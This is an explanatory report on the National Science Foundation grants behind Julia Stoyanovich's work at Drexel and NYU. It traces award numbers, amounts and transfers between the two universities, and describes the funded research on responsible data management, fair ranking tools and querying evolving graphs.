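# NSF grants to Julia Stoyanovich for responsible data science at NYU

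## The awards, their amounts and their dates

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds university research and teaching in science and engineering. Since 2015 it has made at least six grants for projects that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), led or helped to lead. The best known supported responsible data science, which studies how to collect, combine and analyze data fairly, in ways that outsiders can check, and without exposing private information. Others funded work on subjects such as preference data, networks that change over time and the training of engineers.

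Stoyanovich joined Drexel University as an assistant professor in 2012 and moved in 2018 to NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, where she became an associate professor in 2021. She is also the founding director of NYU's Center for Responsible AI. In *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025), she told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that her research aims to bring legal requirements and ethical norms into the design and use of AI and data systems. When she left Drexel in 2018, one large grant was already running there, and another began that year.

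### How an NSF grant works

A researcher writes the proposal for an NSF grant and leads the work as principal investigator (PI), sometimes with co-PIs, but the university receives the money, hires the staff and keeps part of the sum for overhead. The amount of a grant is therefore the project's budget, not the researcher's income.

Every grant has a seven-digit number and a public award record that gives its title, abstract, institution, dates and amount. The first two digits of the number stand for a fiscal year, so 17 means 2017 and 25 means 2025. This helps in tracing Stoyanovich's grants from one university to the other.

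When several universities share a project, NSF can make a separate grant to each. The grants have the same title and nearly the same abstract, but each has its own number and amount. Press offices tend to announce the total for the whole project, which readers can easily mistake for one university's budget.

A PI who moves to another university can also transfer a grant there if the old university agrees to give it up. NSF deducts the transferred money from the original grant and puts it into a new grant, with a new number, at the new university. The research continues unchanged, but papers written before the move credit the old number and later papers credit the new one, so one project can look like two.

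An award record can show two sums. The estimated total is what NSF expects to pay over the life of the project, and the obligated sum is what it has legally committed so far. NSF commits all the money for a standard grant at the start but commits money for a continuing grant in installments, and it can add supplements to either kind. An obligated sum copied from an early record may therefore be too low. For example, according to HigherGov's *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Inference*, the obligated sum for an NYU neuroscience grant unrelated to Stoyanovich has grown from $1,000,000 to $1,250,000 since NSF made the grant in September 2021.

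### The list of awards

The table covers the NSF grants on which Stoyanovich was PI, co-PI or a named lead investigator. The last column gives the amount that went to her university, because this figure is most often confused with a project's total.

| Award | NSF number | Institution | Role | Dates | Amount to her university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRII: Managing Preference Data | Not found | Drexel | PI | 2015–2017 | Not found |
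| USICCS: Aggregation Methods for Partial Preferences | Not found | Drexel | Not stated | 2015–2017 | Not found |
| BIGDATA: Foundations of Responsible Data Management | 1741047 at Drexel; 1926250 at NYU (apparent continuation) | Drexel, then NYU | PI | September 2017 – August 2021 | Not found (whole project: $1.5 or $1.6 million) |
| CAREER: Querying Evolving Graphs | 1916505 at NYU | NYU, apparently after a start at Drexel | PI | 2018–2023 | Not found |
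| FIDES: Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems | 1934464 | NYU | A lead investigator | 2019–2021 | Not found (whole project: $2 or $2.5 million) |
| Transforming Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research through Engineering Education | 2520637 | NYU | PI | September 2025 – August 2028 | $399,999 |

"Not found" means that this report has no NSF record, or direct copy of one, to support an amount for that row. NSF publishes an amount for every grant, so the entry does not mean that the agency kept the sum secret or that the grant was small.

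The table is based mainly on Stoyanovich's own list of grants and fellowships, which gives titles and years but not award numbers or amounts. The list includes her two oldest NSF grants, both from her years at Drexel. One came from the Research Initiation Initiative (CRII), an NSF program for computer scientists in their first years as faculty. The other came from a program for joint work by American and Israeli computer scientists. It supplemented an award of the same title from the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, a separate funder whose money should not be counted in an NSF total.

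The Computing Innovations Fellowship, which Stoyanovich held as a postdoctoral researcher from 2009 to 2011, often appears next to these grants and is easy to count as one by mistake. NYU Tandon's faculty profile, *Julia Stoyanovich*, describes it as a fellowship of NSF and the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments. It supported her as a fellow, before she had a faculty post from which to lead a grant.

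The other is the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), a US government honor for researchers near the start of their careers. Its name resembles that of the CAREER award, and NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich receives Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE)* mentions both in one sentence. Unlike CAREER, which is a five-year research grant, PECASE is a distinction for which NSF recommended her. NSF's *Julia Stoyanovich* lists it among the agency's honorary awards, with the year 2025.

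### The BIGDATA award and the money that moved

BIGDATA was an NSF program for research on the foundations and applications of large-scale data analysis. Its full name in the call for proposals was *Critical Techniques, Technologies and Methodologies for Advancing Foundations and Applications*. The BIGDATA grant that Stoyanovich led funded her project on responsible data management. Exel Magazine already used the name Data Responsibly for the NSF-funded work in an article from her time at Drexel.

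The usual figure for this grant, $1.6 million, comes from the University of Washington's announcement *Responsible Data Science*. According to the announcement, NSF awarded the money to Drexel "in collaboration with" Washington, the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It names Stoyanovich as PI and Bill Howe (Washington), H. V. Jagadish (Michigan) and Gerome Miklau (Amherst) as co-PIs. It lists Stoyanovich at NYU, so it was written or revised after the move.

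The $1.6 million in the announcement was the total for a collaborative project with separate grants, though a quick reader could take it as Drexel's alone. Amherst's grant, number 1741254, was for $365,000 and ran from September 2017 to August 2021, according to a copy of the entry on Grantome, a website that republishes grant data.

Even that total is slightly uncertain. Howe's curriculum vitae, which lists the grant under collaborative research, gives $1,500,000. A true sum of about $1.55 million would round to either figure, but neither source gives a breakdown to check this against.

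Subtracting Amherst's $365,000 leaves between $1,135,000 and $1,235,000 for Drexel, Washington and Michigan together. Dividing that by three would not give a reliable figure for Stoyanovich's share at Drexel, because partners in a collaborative project draw up separate budgets, and the PI's campus may well have had more to pay for than the others. The Drexel figure has to come from the record for award 1741047.

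*A Technical Research Agenda in Data Ethics and Responsible Data Management*, a 2018 conference session by Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish, lists that number. From 2019, papers on the same line of research appear in NSF's database of publications under a different number, 1926250. The new number begins with 19, although the project began in 2017. A transfer would explain this, with the grant set up at Drexel in 2017 and again at NYU after its PI changed jobs. The evidence is circumstantial, based on dates and paper credits, but I know of no better explanation.

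When a PI changes universities and NSF moves the unspent money to a new grant, adding the amounts in the two records may count some of the money twice. For example, the first university might spend $30,000 of a hypothetical $100,000 grant before the PI leaves, and NSF would move the remaining $70,000 to a new grant at the second university. The project would still cost NSF $100,000. But if someone used a copy of the first record made before the move, which listed $100,000, and added the $70,000 from the new record, the total would be $170,000.

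A reader can also undercount by dropping one of the two amounts as a duplicate if the old Drexel record already shows the reduced sum of $30,000. Before adding the amounts of awards 1741047 and 1926250, a reader needs to know whether the Drexel amount dates from before or after the transfer. The estimated total and the obligated sum on the Drexel record may show this, because a gap between them could be the money transferred.

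### CAREER, FIDES and the newest grant

The CAREER award raises the same question, with less evidence to answer it. Stoyanovich dates the award from 2018 to 2023 and gives its subject as querying evolving graphs, which are networks recorded with the times at which their parts existed. NSF's publications database lists a paper on this subject under award 1916505. That number's prefix is again a year later than the grant's start, which suggests an earlier number at Drexel. A CAREER grant has a single PI and no co-PIs, so whatever the amount was, there are no parallel grants to partner campuses to subtract. Adding the Drexel and NYU records together could still count the same money twice.

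FIDES began after the move, and its NYU award number raises no such problem. *The Many Facets of Data Equity*, a 2021 workshop paper by Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, credits award 1934464. Michigan led the project and had its own grant, 1934565. The Michigan Institute for Data Science names five lead investigators on its project page, *Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems*: three at Michigan, Howe at Washington and Stoyanovich at NYU.

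Sources differ on the size of the FIDES grant. Michigan News' *U-M receives $2M NSF grant to explore data equity systems* (2019) put it at $2 million in September of that year, and Howe gives the same figure, with dates of 2019 to 2021. The University of Michigan's *MIDAS leads multi-university collaboration on data equity systems* (2021) put it at $2.5 million. NSF may have added a supplement in between, or the university may have counted differently; neither announcement explains the change. The fields for dates and amount are empty in Grantome's copy of the Michigan record. It is also unclear how the partners divided the money, including how much went to NYU.

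The newest grant, 2520637, is a standard grant under NSF's Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2) program. A copy of the NSF record lists Stoyanovich as PI and NYU as the recipient. The grant pays for teaching materials and faculty training. NSF has obligated the full estimated total of $399,999 for the period from September 1, 2025 to August 31, 2028.

### Other numbers in the papers

Paper credits list several other award numbers. MIDAS identifies one, 1902959, as FORDS, a workshop grant on the foundations of responsible data science. Howe lists himself as PI of FORDS, with a budget of about $100,000 for 2019 to 2020, and names no partner. Stoyanovich opened a joint video meeting of the FORDS and FIDES teams on March 25 and 26, 2020, but that is not enough to count the grant as hers, so the table omits it.

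MIDAS also cites grant 1740996 as earlier work by the same team. The number is close to those of the 2017 Drexel and Amherst grants, so it probably belongs to the Washington or Michigan part of the BIGDATA project. If so, it funded the same project at a different university from Stoyanovich's.

It is unclear whether two more awards, 1916647 and 1922658, belong on Stoyanovich's list. NSF's publications database lists 1916647 with 1926250 on a 2019 workshop paper, and 1922658 with 1926250 and 1934464 on a 2020 article. The listings don't give a title, PI or university for the awards. A paper can credit a grant that paid a co-author or a student, or that covered a small part of the work, so I would not add either award until its record shows her as PI or co-PI.

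### The total

There is no reliable total yet for NSF's grants to Drexel and NYU for Stoyanovich's projects. The 2025 grant, for $399,999, is the only one whose amount an NSF record links to both Stoyanovich as PI and her university. The total is surely much higher, since this figure excludes five other grants, including a five-year CAREER award and her part of two collaborative projects worth millions.

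Adding up the announced amounts, by contrast, gives too high a total. BIGDATA and FIDES together come to between $3.5 million and $4.1 million, depending on the figures used, but that includes money for Amherst, Michigan and Washington as well as for Drexel and NYU. An accurate total would require the Drexel and NYU amounts for each grant, with the transferred money counted once.

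## The research funded under Data, Responsibly

The BIGDATA award paid for research on the steps that come before anyone trains a model. According to its abstract, which Grantome reproduces, machine learning researchers had concentrated on fairness in the last step, data analysis. The project would study problems that arise "upstream from data analysis", when people select, clean, join and share datasets.

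This can happen in a join. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will have complications. It has two tables of 1,000 patients, one with ages and addresses and the other with medical histories, and 300 of the patients in each are older. The hospital can use only the patients who appear in both tables. If 560 of the 700 younger patients match but only 90 of the 300 older ones do, the share of older patients falls from 30% to about 14%. Neither table looked unbalanced, and the hospital hasn't trained a model yet. Stoyanovich and Howe warn of this effect in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*.

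The choice of data can do similar damage. In EXEL Magazine's *Can Data Have an Agenda?* (2018), Stoyanovich gives the example of software that directs patrol cars. Police records reflect where officers patrolled heavily as well as where crime happened, so the software may send cars back to the same streets.

### The three aims

One aim of the award was to help people find, profile and combine datasets responsibly. Profiling means summarizing what a dataset contains, including its gaps.

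The investigators also wanted users to be able to include a fairness or diversity requirement in a query, or request to a database, and the system to check or enforce it. For example, a university might ask for its ten highest-scoring applicants with at least three from a certain group, and the software would find a selection that met the requirement.

The remaining aim was data protection, including ways to share sensitive data. One approach is to publish synthetic data, artificial records with statistical patterns like those of the real ones. The University of Washington's list of the project's papers includes one on DataSynthesizer, a tool that generates such data. But Stoyanovich, Howe and their co-author Haoyue Ping presented it at a conference in June 2017, about two months before the grant began, so it is better seen as groundwork than as a result.

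The abstract also includes a plan to study the tradeoff between privacy and transparency. Suppose an agency serves four people from a small minority and adds random noise to its published counts, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was counted. The published count might be one or seven. The noise protects the four people, but it also means outsiders can't rely on the count to check whether the agency neglects the minority. As a partial solution, Stoyanovich and Howe suggest publishing a short description of the data's known biases and of the privacy method, even when the data must stay closed.

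### Labels for rankings and datasets

They called such a description a "nutritional label", after the labels on food. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the first working version, a web tool called Ranking Facts, while Stoyanovich was still at Drexel. The paper credits the BIGDATA award, and its footnotes link grant 1740996 to Howe, which supports the view that the grant was Washington's part of the project.

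The user uploads a table with no missing values, picks the columns that should count toward the score and gives each a weight. The user also picks a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Ranking Facts sorts the table by score and produces a label with several panels:

- **Recipe** lists the columns in the formula and their weights.
- **Ingredients** lists the columns most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not they are in the formula.
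- **Stability** estimates how easily small changes would reorder the list. The tool fits a line to the scores and, in the published example, calls the ranking unstable if the slope is 0.25 or lower, because neighbors then have nearly equal scores.
- **Fairness** gives the results of three statistical tests.
- **Diversity** compares the make-up of the top ten with that of the whole list.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on computer science departments, 1,000 people in a German credit dataset and 6,889 people scored by COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The formula for ranking departments included applicants' average scores on the GRE, an admissions test. A reader who saw only the formula would not have known that these scores had little to do with the final order, or that only large departments made the top ten.

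The demonstration didn't test whether labels lead people to better decisions. The fairness panel handled only attributes with two values, so it could compare men with women but not several ethnic groups at once.

A year later, some of the same researchers extended the idea from rankings to datasets with MithraLabel, which acknowledges funding from Michigan's shares of both BIGDATA and FIDES. The user supplies a dataset and a task, and the system builds a label from panels that help the user judge whether the data suit the task. The code is public in UIC-InDeXLab's *Dataset Nutritional Labels* repository.

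### One place in the top ten

Suppose a group makes up 40% of the applicants for a scholarship but holds only one of the top ten places. The simplest check is to compare the group's 10% share of the top ten with its 40% share of the applicants. Proportional representation would give the group four places.

A statistical test measures how often a gap this large would arise by chance. If each of the ten places were filled by a separate draw, with a 40% chance of picking someone from the group, the chance of selecting no members would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of selecting exactly one would be 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or about 4.0%. The sum, about 4.6%, is the p-value, which is the probability of selecting at most one member if group membership made no difference.

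The software would mark the ranking unfair at the common cutoff of 5% but pass it at 1%. The ranking would pass at 5% if the test also counted equally unlikely results in the group's favor, because the p-value would then be about 5.9%.

The position of the one successful applicant matters too. Ranking Facts includes a measure called FA\*IR, which examines the top one, the top two and so on down the list. If the group's only member is in tenth place, the first nine places contain nobody from the group, and the chance of that is only about 1.0%. If the member is in first place, the early part of the list looks fine. (A test that makes many comparisons needs a stricter cutoff, since each one is another chance of a false alarm.)

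These numbers don't show why the gap exists. The score may undervalue the group's achievements, earlier schooling may have been unequal, or the records may contain errors. The tests also use the applicants as the standard of comparison, but the scholarship may have discouraged some people from applying. A p-value of 4.6% doesn't mean there is a 95.4% chance of discrimination.

### Finding fairer weights

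Ranking Facts could report a problem but not fix it. *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that suggests new weights when a ranking misses a fairness target. In the paper's example, an admissions officer gives equal weight to school grades and SAT scores and picks the top 500 applicants. The officer expects at least 200 women but finds 150. The system proposes weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the SAT, which meet the target and stay close to the original choice. The version published in 2019 credits both BIGDATA and FIDES.

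The method works because most small changes in the weights don't change the order of the list. Take one applicant with scores of 1 and 2 on two tests, and another with 2 and 1. They tie when the tests have equal weight, and the second applicant is ahead whenever the first test counts for more. Each pair of applicants has at most one point where their order switches, so the software can find all these points, sort them and check fairness once in each interval between them. It does this slow work in advance, so when a user proposes weights, it only has to look up the nearest interval that passes.

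With more than two scores, the intervals become regions in a space of many dimensions, and the method uses approximation to keep the computation manageable. The fairness rule, which Asudeh and colleagues call an oracle, can be any test that gives a yes or no for an ordered list.

The researchers tried 100 random sets of weights for three scores in the COMPAS data. The rule was that African Americans, about half of the dataset, could make up at most 60% of the top 30%. Of the resulting rankings, 52 already met the rule, and the system found an alternative for each of the other 48.

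Asudeh and colleagues describe these alternatives as close to the originals, which is generous for some of them. They measure distance as the angle between sets of weights. All 48 alternatives were within 0.6 radians of the originals, and 38 were within 0.4. In a ranking that weights two scores equally, a turn of 0.6 radians would change the weights from 50:50 to about 16:84, which an admissions officer would probably not consider a small adjustment.

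Finding an alternative took less than 200 millionths of a second, but preparing the data could be slow. Preparing a sample of 1,000 records from a database of 1.3 million flights took about 21 minutes. The weights the researchers found using the sample also met the rule on the full database.

A different test on COMPAS shows the method's limits better. The score favored younger people, and the rule capped the share of people aged 35 or under in the top 100. The only weights that passed gave almost no influence to age, one of the two things the user wanted to measure.

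*MithraRanking* (Guan, Asudeh and colleagues, 2019) turned the method into a web tool. Users pick the scoring columns from drop-down menus and set their weights with sliders. If the tool finds no acceptable weights, users can search longer, accept larger changes, choose another formula, relax the fairness rule, or conclude that the dataset is wrong for the task.

### Testing the preparation of data

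Unlike rankings with hand-picked weights, classifiers learn from past cases to sort people into categories such as good and bad credit risks. By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers fairer, but Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) argued in *FairPrep* that some comparisons of these methods were unreliable. In one earlier benchmark, researchers had used the test data to choose their models' settings, which can make models look better than they would on new data. They had also deleted every record with a missing value.

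FairPrep is a framework for running such comparisons properly. The user supplies a dataset and chooses a way to fill gaps, a classifier and a method for making it fairer. The software divides the records into three sets. It learns from the first, lets the user choose a model on the second and keeps the third hidden until the end. It then reports dozens of measures of accuracy and fairness, for everyone and for each group. The researchers tried it on three datasets:

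| Dataset | Runs | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 1,000 people | 1,344 | Whether they tuned the classifier's settings | Tuning often raised accuracy and made the fairness results less variable |
| Firefighter promotions, 118 people | 216 | Whether they put the numbers on a common scale | Without scaling, one type of classifier was often right less than half the time |
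| Adult census data, 32,561 people | 530 | Whether they deleted incomplete records or filled the gaps | Filling the gaps made no significant difference to fairness between groups |

Schelter and colleagues suggest, based on the first result, that fairness methods had looked erratic in earlier work partly because nobody had tuned the underlying classifiers. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small dataset, and they couldn't directly reproduce the earlier results.

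The census data had gaps in 2,399 records, and country of origin was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Deleting incomplete records would therefore remove a larger share of the non-white group. Once the researchers filled the gaps, the classifier was more accurate on these records than on complete ones, probably because fewer of these people had high incomes and low earners were easier to classify. According to the paper's abstract, the choice of cleaning method can affect how well fairness methods work, but this experiment offers little support for that. The version published in 2020 credits BIGDATA and FIDES.

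FairPrep required users to build their experiment inside its framework. Stoyanovich and Schelter, who had both worked on FairPrep, then worked with Grafberger on mlinspect, a tool for code that data scientists had already written. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* presented the tool in 2021, again crediting BIGDATA and FIDES.

mlinspect takes a Python script and a list of checks. While the script runs, mlinspect maps its operations, such as joins and filters, and counts the members of each group before and after them. If a group's share changes by more than a set amount, mlinspect warns the user and identifies the operation responsible. In the hospital example, it could flag the join that cut older patients from 30% to 14%, even if the script had deleted the age column before the join, because it tracks each patient's age group throughout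 the program. Other checks look for columns that may be illegal to use, such as race, and for surnames missing from a standard language dataset, which are often rare and non-Western.

Grafberger and colleagues measured mlinspect's speed on tables of 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows. The extra running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rows. They didn't measure how many real errors the tool finds or how many false alarms it raises. The prototype also couldn't yet handle loops or users' own functions. A change in a group's share of the data isn't always a mistake. For example, a study of pregnancy should exclude men.

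*Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"* (2024) keeps mlinspect's approach but points out that mlinspect and several similar tools assume data scientists already know what kind of error to look for. It proposes software that runs altered copies of a program in the background and suggests improvements while the user is still writing the code.

### FIDES and data equity

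FIDES took these ideas beyond single tools. Its investigators wrote of "data equity", which covers fairness in how people collect and use data as well as in what a model predicts. The project was to lay the groundwork for a national institute that would let researchers use sensitive data while preventing misuse. According to its abstract on the MIDAS project page, misused data can harm underrepresented groups, but restricting access to data slows research in areas such as human services, which have the most to gain from it.

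The name was older than the grant. Stoyanovich, Howe and others had used "Fides" in 2017 for a proposed platform for responsible data science.

The plan included nutritional labels for data and models, and methods for reducing privacy risks and bias when researchers combine data from several sources. It also proposed numerical summaries of data by place and time that researchers could reuse without combining the original datasets again. The first areas of study would include housing, education and transport. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Howe, Jagadish and Stoyanovich (2020) argued in *The Future of Privacy is Data Equity* that technical, legal and social systems for using data should all treat equity as a basic design requirement.

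That year, the same three researchers set out a wider research agenda in *Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish, 2020). It focuses on automated decision systems, which process data about people and help to make decisions that matter to their lives. These systems combine human and automated judgment and may or may not use AI, so a simple points formula that a city uses to rank families for housing could count. *Responsible Data Management*, which credits both grants, calls on database researchers to help design and oversee such systems, and to consider people's values and beliefs as well as speed and accuracy.

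A 2022 article by Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues, also titled *Responsible Data Management*, has two more authors and adds that designers remain responsible for a system after it goes into use.

### Who decides what is fair

One objection to all these tools is that software can check whether a fairness rule is met but can't determine whether it is the right rule. Group fairness means that the people who receive a benefit resemble the whole population in composition. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar treatment. In the scholarship example, moving three more members of the group into the top ten would satisfy group fairness, but an applicant who lost a place despite a higher score could argue that the change violated individual fairness.

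Asudeh and colleagues accept this point. They write that the two ideas reflect "intrinsically different world views" and that satisfying both may require tradeoffs. They chose to work on group fairness, and their system leaves both the rule and the final choice of weights to the user. This is a reasonable division of labor, but the user is the admissions officer, and the software gives applicants no say in the rule.

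In an experiment reported in *Balancing Act*, 480 people judged the fairness of an imaginary scholarship scheme. They relied heavily on the applicants' scores, and there was some evidence that they preferred one common measure of fair ranking to another. Some favored awards based on merit.

The 2020 agenda's call to reason about values implies that better algorithms won't be enough. NJIT's *Responsible Design and Validation of Algorithmic Rankers* describes a later NSF project on ranking based on the same premise. The project aims to identify cases where a technical fix is insufficient and an institution should collect more data or choose people in another way.

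## The CAREER award and research on changing networks

Stoyanovich's CAREER award, "Querying Evolving Graphs", supports research on databases that record how networks change, such as who writes papers with whom or where taxis carry passengers. In *Querying Billion-Edge Evolving Property Graphs with Portal*, slides for a 2020 talk that name the award, Stoyanovich describes the goal as analysis software that is easy to use, handles very large networks and can be extended. She doesn't mention fairness in the slides. CAREER grants also include a teaching component, so the money could fund educational work as well as research.

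The grant written for Stoyanovich's fairness research was BIGDATA, not the CAREER award. Her NYU Tandon profile can be misread on this point because it mentions a CAREER award without its title and describes her work on fairness, transparency and data protection in the next sentence. The award's title appears only in a list further down. That list also includes a 2018 grant from NSF and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, "Databases Meet Computational Social Choice", with Stoyanovich as co-PI. This brings her known NSF grants to at least seven.

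### Paths through time

In computing, a graph is a network of nodes joined by links, called edges. A property graph stores facts about the nodes and edges, such as a person's university. An evolving property graph also records when each node and edge existed and when each fact was true. The example below comes from *Zooming Out on an Evolving Graph* (Aghasadeghi, Moffitt and colleagues, 2020), with the paper's numbered time points written as months.

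| Person or link | Months | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | January–June | MIT |
| Bob | February–April | No school |
| Bob | May–August | Carnegie Mellon (CMU) |
| Cat | January–August | MIT |
| Ann–Bob | February–June | Co-authors |
| Bob–Cat | July–August | Co-authors |

Suppose an idea can pass between two people only while they are co-authors. There is no path from Ann to Cat in any single month, but Ann could tell Bob in June, and Bob could tell Cat in July. Computer scientists call this kind of route through time a journey. There is no journey from Cat to Ann, because Bob and Cat start working together only after Ann has left. If Bob and Cat had started in June, there would have been a path within one month, and ideas could have traveled both ways.

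A graph without dates would show Ann linked to Bob and Bob linked to Cat, which would wrongly suggest that Cat's ideas could reach Ann.

Formally, Aghasadeghi and colleagues define an evolving property graph, which they call a TGraph, as six components, (V, E, L, ρ, ξ, λ). V is the set of nodes, E the set of edges and L the set of property labels, such as "school". The other three are functions:

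- ρ gives the two nodes that each edge connects.
- ξ takes a node or edge and a time, and returns true if the node or edge exists then.
- λ takes a node or edge, a label and a time, and returns the property's value. For Bob, "school" and June, it returns CMU.

An edge can exist only while both of its nodes do, and a property can have a value only while its node or edge exists. Two people can have several edges between them, each with its own history.

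*Temporal Graph Algebra* (Moffitt and Stoyanovich, 2017) describes problems with two simpler ways to represent a changing network. The first stores time as an ordinary property, so each change requires a new node. The second keeps a separate graph, or snapshot, for each moment. Snapshots make it easy to find a path within one month, but queries on them can't refer explicitly to time, as a search for journeys must.

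### Portal and its algebra

Portal is software that implements this model. Work on it began at Drexel well before the CAREER award started in March 2018. *Querying Evolving Graphs with Portal* (2016) proposed the TGraph and a set of operations for querying it. *Towards a distributed infrastructure for evolving graph analytics*, by Vera Moffitt and Stoyanovich, described Portal that same year as an open-source system still under development. Moffitt, whose doctoral work Stoyanovich advised, then wrote her thesis, *Framework for Querying and Analysis of Evolving Graphs* (2017).

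The operations form an algebra. Just as adding two numbers gives another number, applying an operation to a TGraph gives another TGraph, so users can chain operations. Some operations combine two graphs or find their differences, while others select part of a graph or change its properties.

For example, Moffitt and Stoyanovich ask whether a network's influential members stay influential. The user first limits the data to five years. Portal then counts each node's incoming links at every point in time, collects each node's counts over the whole period, and turns them into a final measure. A node with a high count in one month and almost none in the others would look different from one with a steady count.

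Stoyanovich also tried the model on New York taxi records from July 2015 to June 2016. Locations were nodes, and each trip was an edge that lasted as long as the trip. The most frequent route was from Penn Station to Grand Central. Far more taxis went from midtown to LaGuardia airport than to the larger JFK. The slides include the question of why, under the heading "Where is my bus?", but no answer. The heading suggests gaps in public transport, which taxi data alone can't establish.

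### Changing the level of detail

*Zooming Out on an Evolving Graph*, which credits the CAREER award, concentrates on two operations. One of these, attribute-based zoom, merges nodes that share a property. If a user merges people by school, nodes for MIT and CMU replace those for Ann, Bob and Cat. MIT has two people from January to June and one in July and August. CMU has one from May.

Links between people also become links between their schools. MIT and CMU are connected in May and June through Ann and Bob, and in July and August through Bob and Cat. Ann and Bob were co-authors from February, but Bob had no school until May, so the earlier months don't count as collaboration between the two schools.

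Window-based zoom changes the units of time, such as from months to quarters. The user then has to decide what to do with a link that existed for only part of a quarter. For example, Bob and Cat were co-authors for two months of the third quarter. Their link is removed if the user requires links to last the whole quarter, but kept if any part of the quarter is enough or if the user chooses "most", which requires more than half.

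Properties can conflict too. Bob has no school in April but is at CMU in May and June, so the user chooses whether the second quarter shows the first value, the last or any of them. Portal also removes a link if the chosen rule has removed the person at either end.

The choice of window can change the answer to a query. If the user puts January to September into one window and keeps every link that existed at any point, Ann, Bob and Cat appear connected at the same time. This removes the order of events, so Cat seems able to reach Ann after all. Aghasadeghi and colleagues present zooming as a tool for exploration, partly because people who record a network often don't know which time scale will be informative. A pattern that shows up at only one scale still needs to be checked against the original dates.

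### Tests on large graphs

Aghasadeghi and colleagues ran the zoom operations on a cluster of 16 machines, each with four processor cores and 32 GB of memory. Portal uses Apache Spark, a system that divides large computations among many machines. The slides list the largest version of each dataset:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTalk, a communication network | 2.9 million | 10.7 million | 179 |
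| SNB, an artificial friendship network | 3.3 million | 202 million | 36 |
| NGrams, words that occur together | 48 million | 1.32 billion | 328 |

The main question was how to store a graph so that both operations run quickly. A series of snapshots is simple to divide among machines, but in many real networks at least 80% of each snapshot repeats the one before. A table like the one for Ann, Bob and Cat avoids the repetition, although Bob's two rows could end up on different machines. Another layout stores each person once, with their full history, which keeps the history together but makes the graph denser and the work harder to split up.

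Layouts that balanced keeping neighbors together with keeping each node's history together were fastest in most cases. The researchers averaged three runs for each test and stopped any run that took longer than 30 minutes. They also saved time by merging identical consecutive records only when an operation required it. Window-based zoom requires merging because it compares different moments, while attribute-based zoom can skip it because it treats each moment separately.

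Systems like this need test data, and real networks with complete histories are scarce. *Generating Evolving Property Graphs with Attribute-Aware Preferential Attachment* (2018) describes a way to generate artificial networks. The researchers modeled a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, including where each had published. Their model predicted new collaborations more accurately than one that used only the existing links.

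In 2020 Stoyanovich listed queries about journeys as work in progress. A later paper that credits the award addresses the related problem of finding patterns whose links must occur in a certain order or within a certain time. It expresses these conditions as timed automata, simple abstract machines that change state as events occur and use clocks to measure the time between them. For example, a user could search for anyone who started working with Bob within a month of Ann's last collaboration with him, and Cat would match.

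The best search method depended on the pattern and on how dense the network was. When the network had few links and the pattern looped back to its starting point, it was better to find complete sets of people first and then check their timing. In dense networks, or for patterns without loops, building up partial matches over time worked best, as long as each partial match stayed connected.

### Fairness papers that credit the award

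Much of the work that credits the award is not about graphs, the subject of its title. NSF's publication database, the Public Access Repository, has at least 12 entries under award 1916505. Three are on evolving graphs: the zoom paper, the test-data generator and the paper on timed automata. The other nine deal with fairness, privacy, transparency, AI education or recourse (ways for people to change an unfavorable decision). Two of those nine are versions of the same study.

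One of these resembles the FairPrep experiments on incomplete records. In more than 26,000 model evaluations, the researchers found that automated data cleaning was unlikely to reduce accuracy but more likely to reduce fairness than to improve it. The result also depended on the fairness measure they used. The new study gives much stronger grounds for caution than FairPrep's small census test, which found no significant effect on fairness.

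Another paper presents Virny, software that compares how well a model works for different groups, including combinations such as older women. Virny also measures how stable and how uncertain the model's predictions are.

The study with two entries tests synthetic data by repeating published social science research with artificial records, which the researchers made using several privacy-protecting methods. If an article concludes that one group earns more than another, for instance, they check whether these records lead to the same conclusion. Many conclusions held up for several of the articles, but some findings were hard to reproduce with any of the methods.

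Two studies simulate recourse. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant but explains that a higher income would have been enough. By the time the applicant earns more, others may have followed the same advice and new applicants may have arrived, so the old target no longer guarantees a loan. In one of the simulations, such advice stayed reliable only under a small set of conditions.

The award also supported a workshop on transparency for 15 people who worked in news and media. Within days, three of them had argued for more transparency, one at a company-wide meeting on AI strategy. This is encouraging, but the group was very small and the follow-up was short.

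These credits show that the award gave some support, but not how much. Even the zoom paper, which is directly on the award's subject, credits it with supporting the work only "in part". The number of papers on each topic doesn't show how the budget was divided either. Nine of the 12 entries are on responsible AI, but building and testing Portal may have cost more than several of the other projects together.

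The test-data paper came out at a 2018 workshop, but its repository entry lists the award number that begins with 19. Someone probably added or updated the credit after the grant moved to NYU.

The teaching component of CAREER grants could explain the paper on AI education, and perhaps the workshop, but it explains Virny and the data-cleaning study less convincingly. More likely, the award helped pay people who worked on several of Stoyanovich's projects. The CAREER award supported some fairness research, but NSF did not make the award for that purpose.

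### The presidential award

The White House announced Stoyanovich's PECASE in January 2025. NYU Tandon's announcement focuses on the use of AI in hiring, lending, education and public service. It also mentions the CAREER award, again without giving its title.

NSF gives the official PECASE citation as "groundbreaking research at the frontiers of science and technology" along with "inspirational leadership". It names no project or field, so it is unclear which research the government meant to honor. Neither the citation nor the university's announcement mentions any money, so there is no reason to add anything to Stoyanovich's NSF total for the award.

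## The Center for Responsible AI and its NSF support

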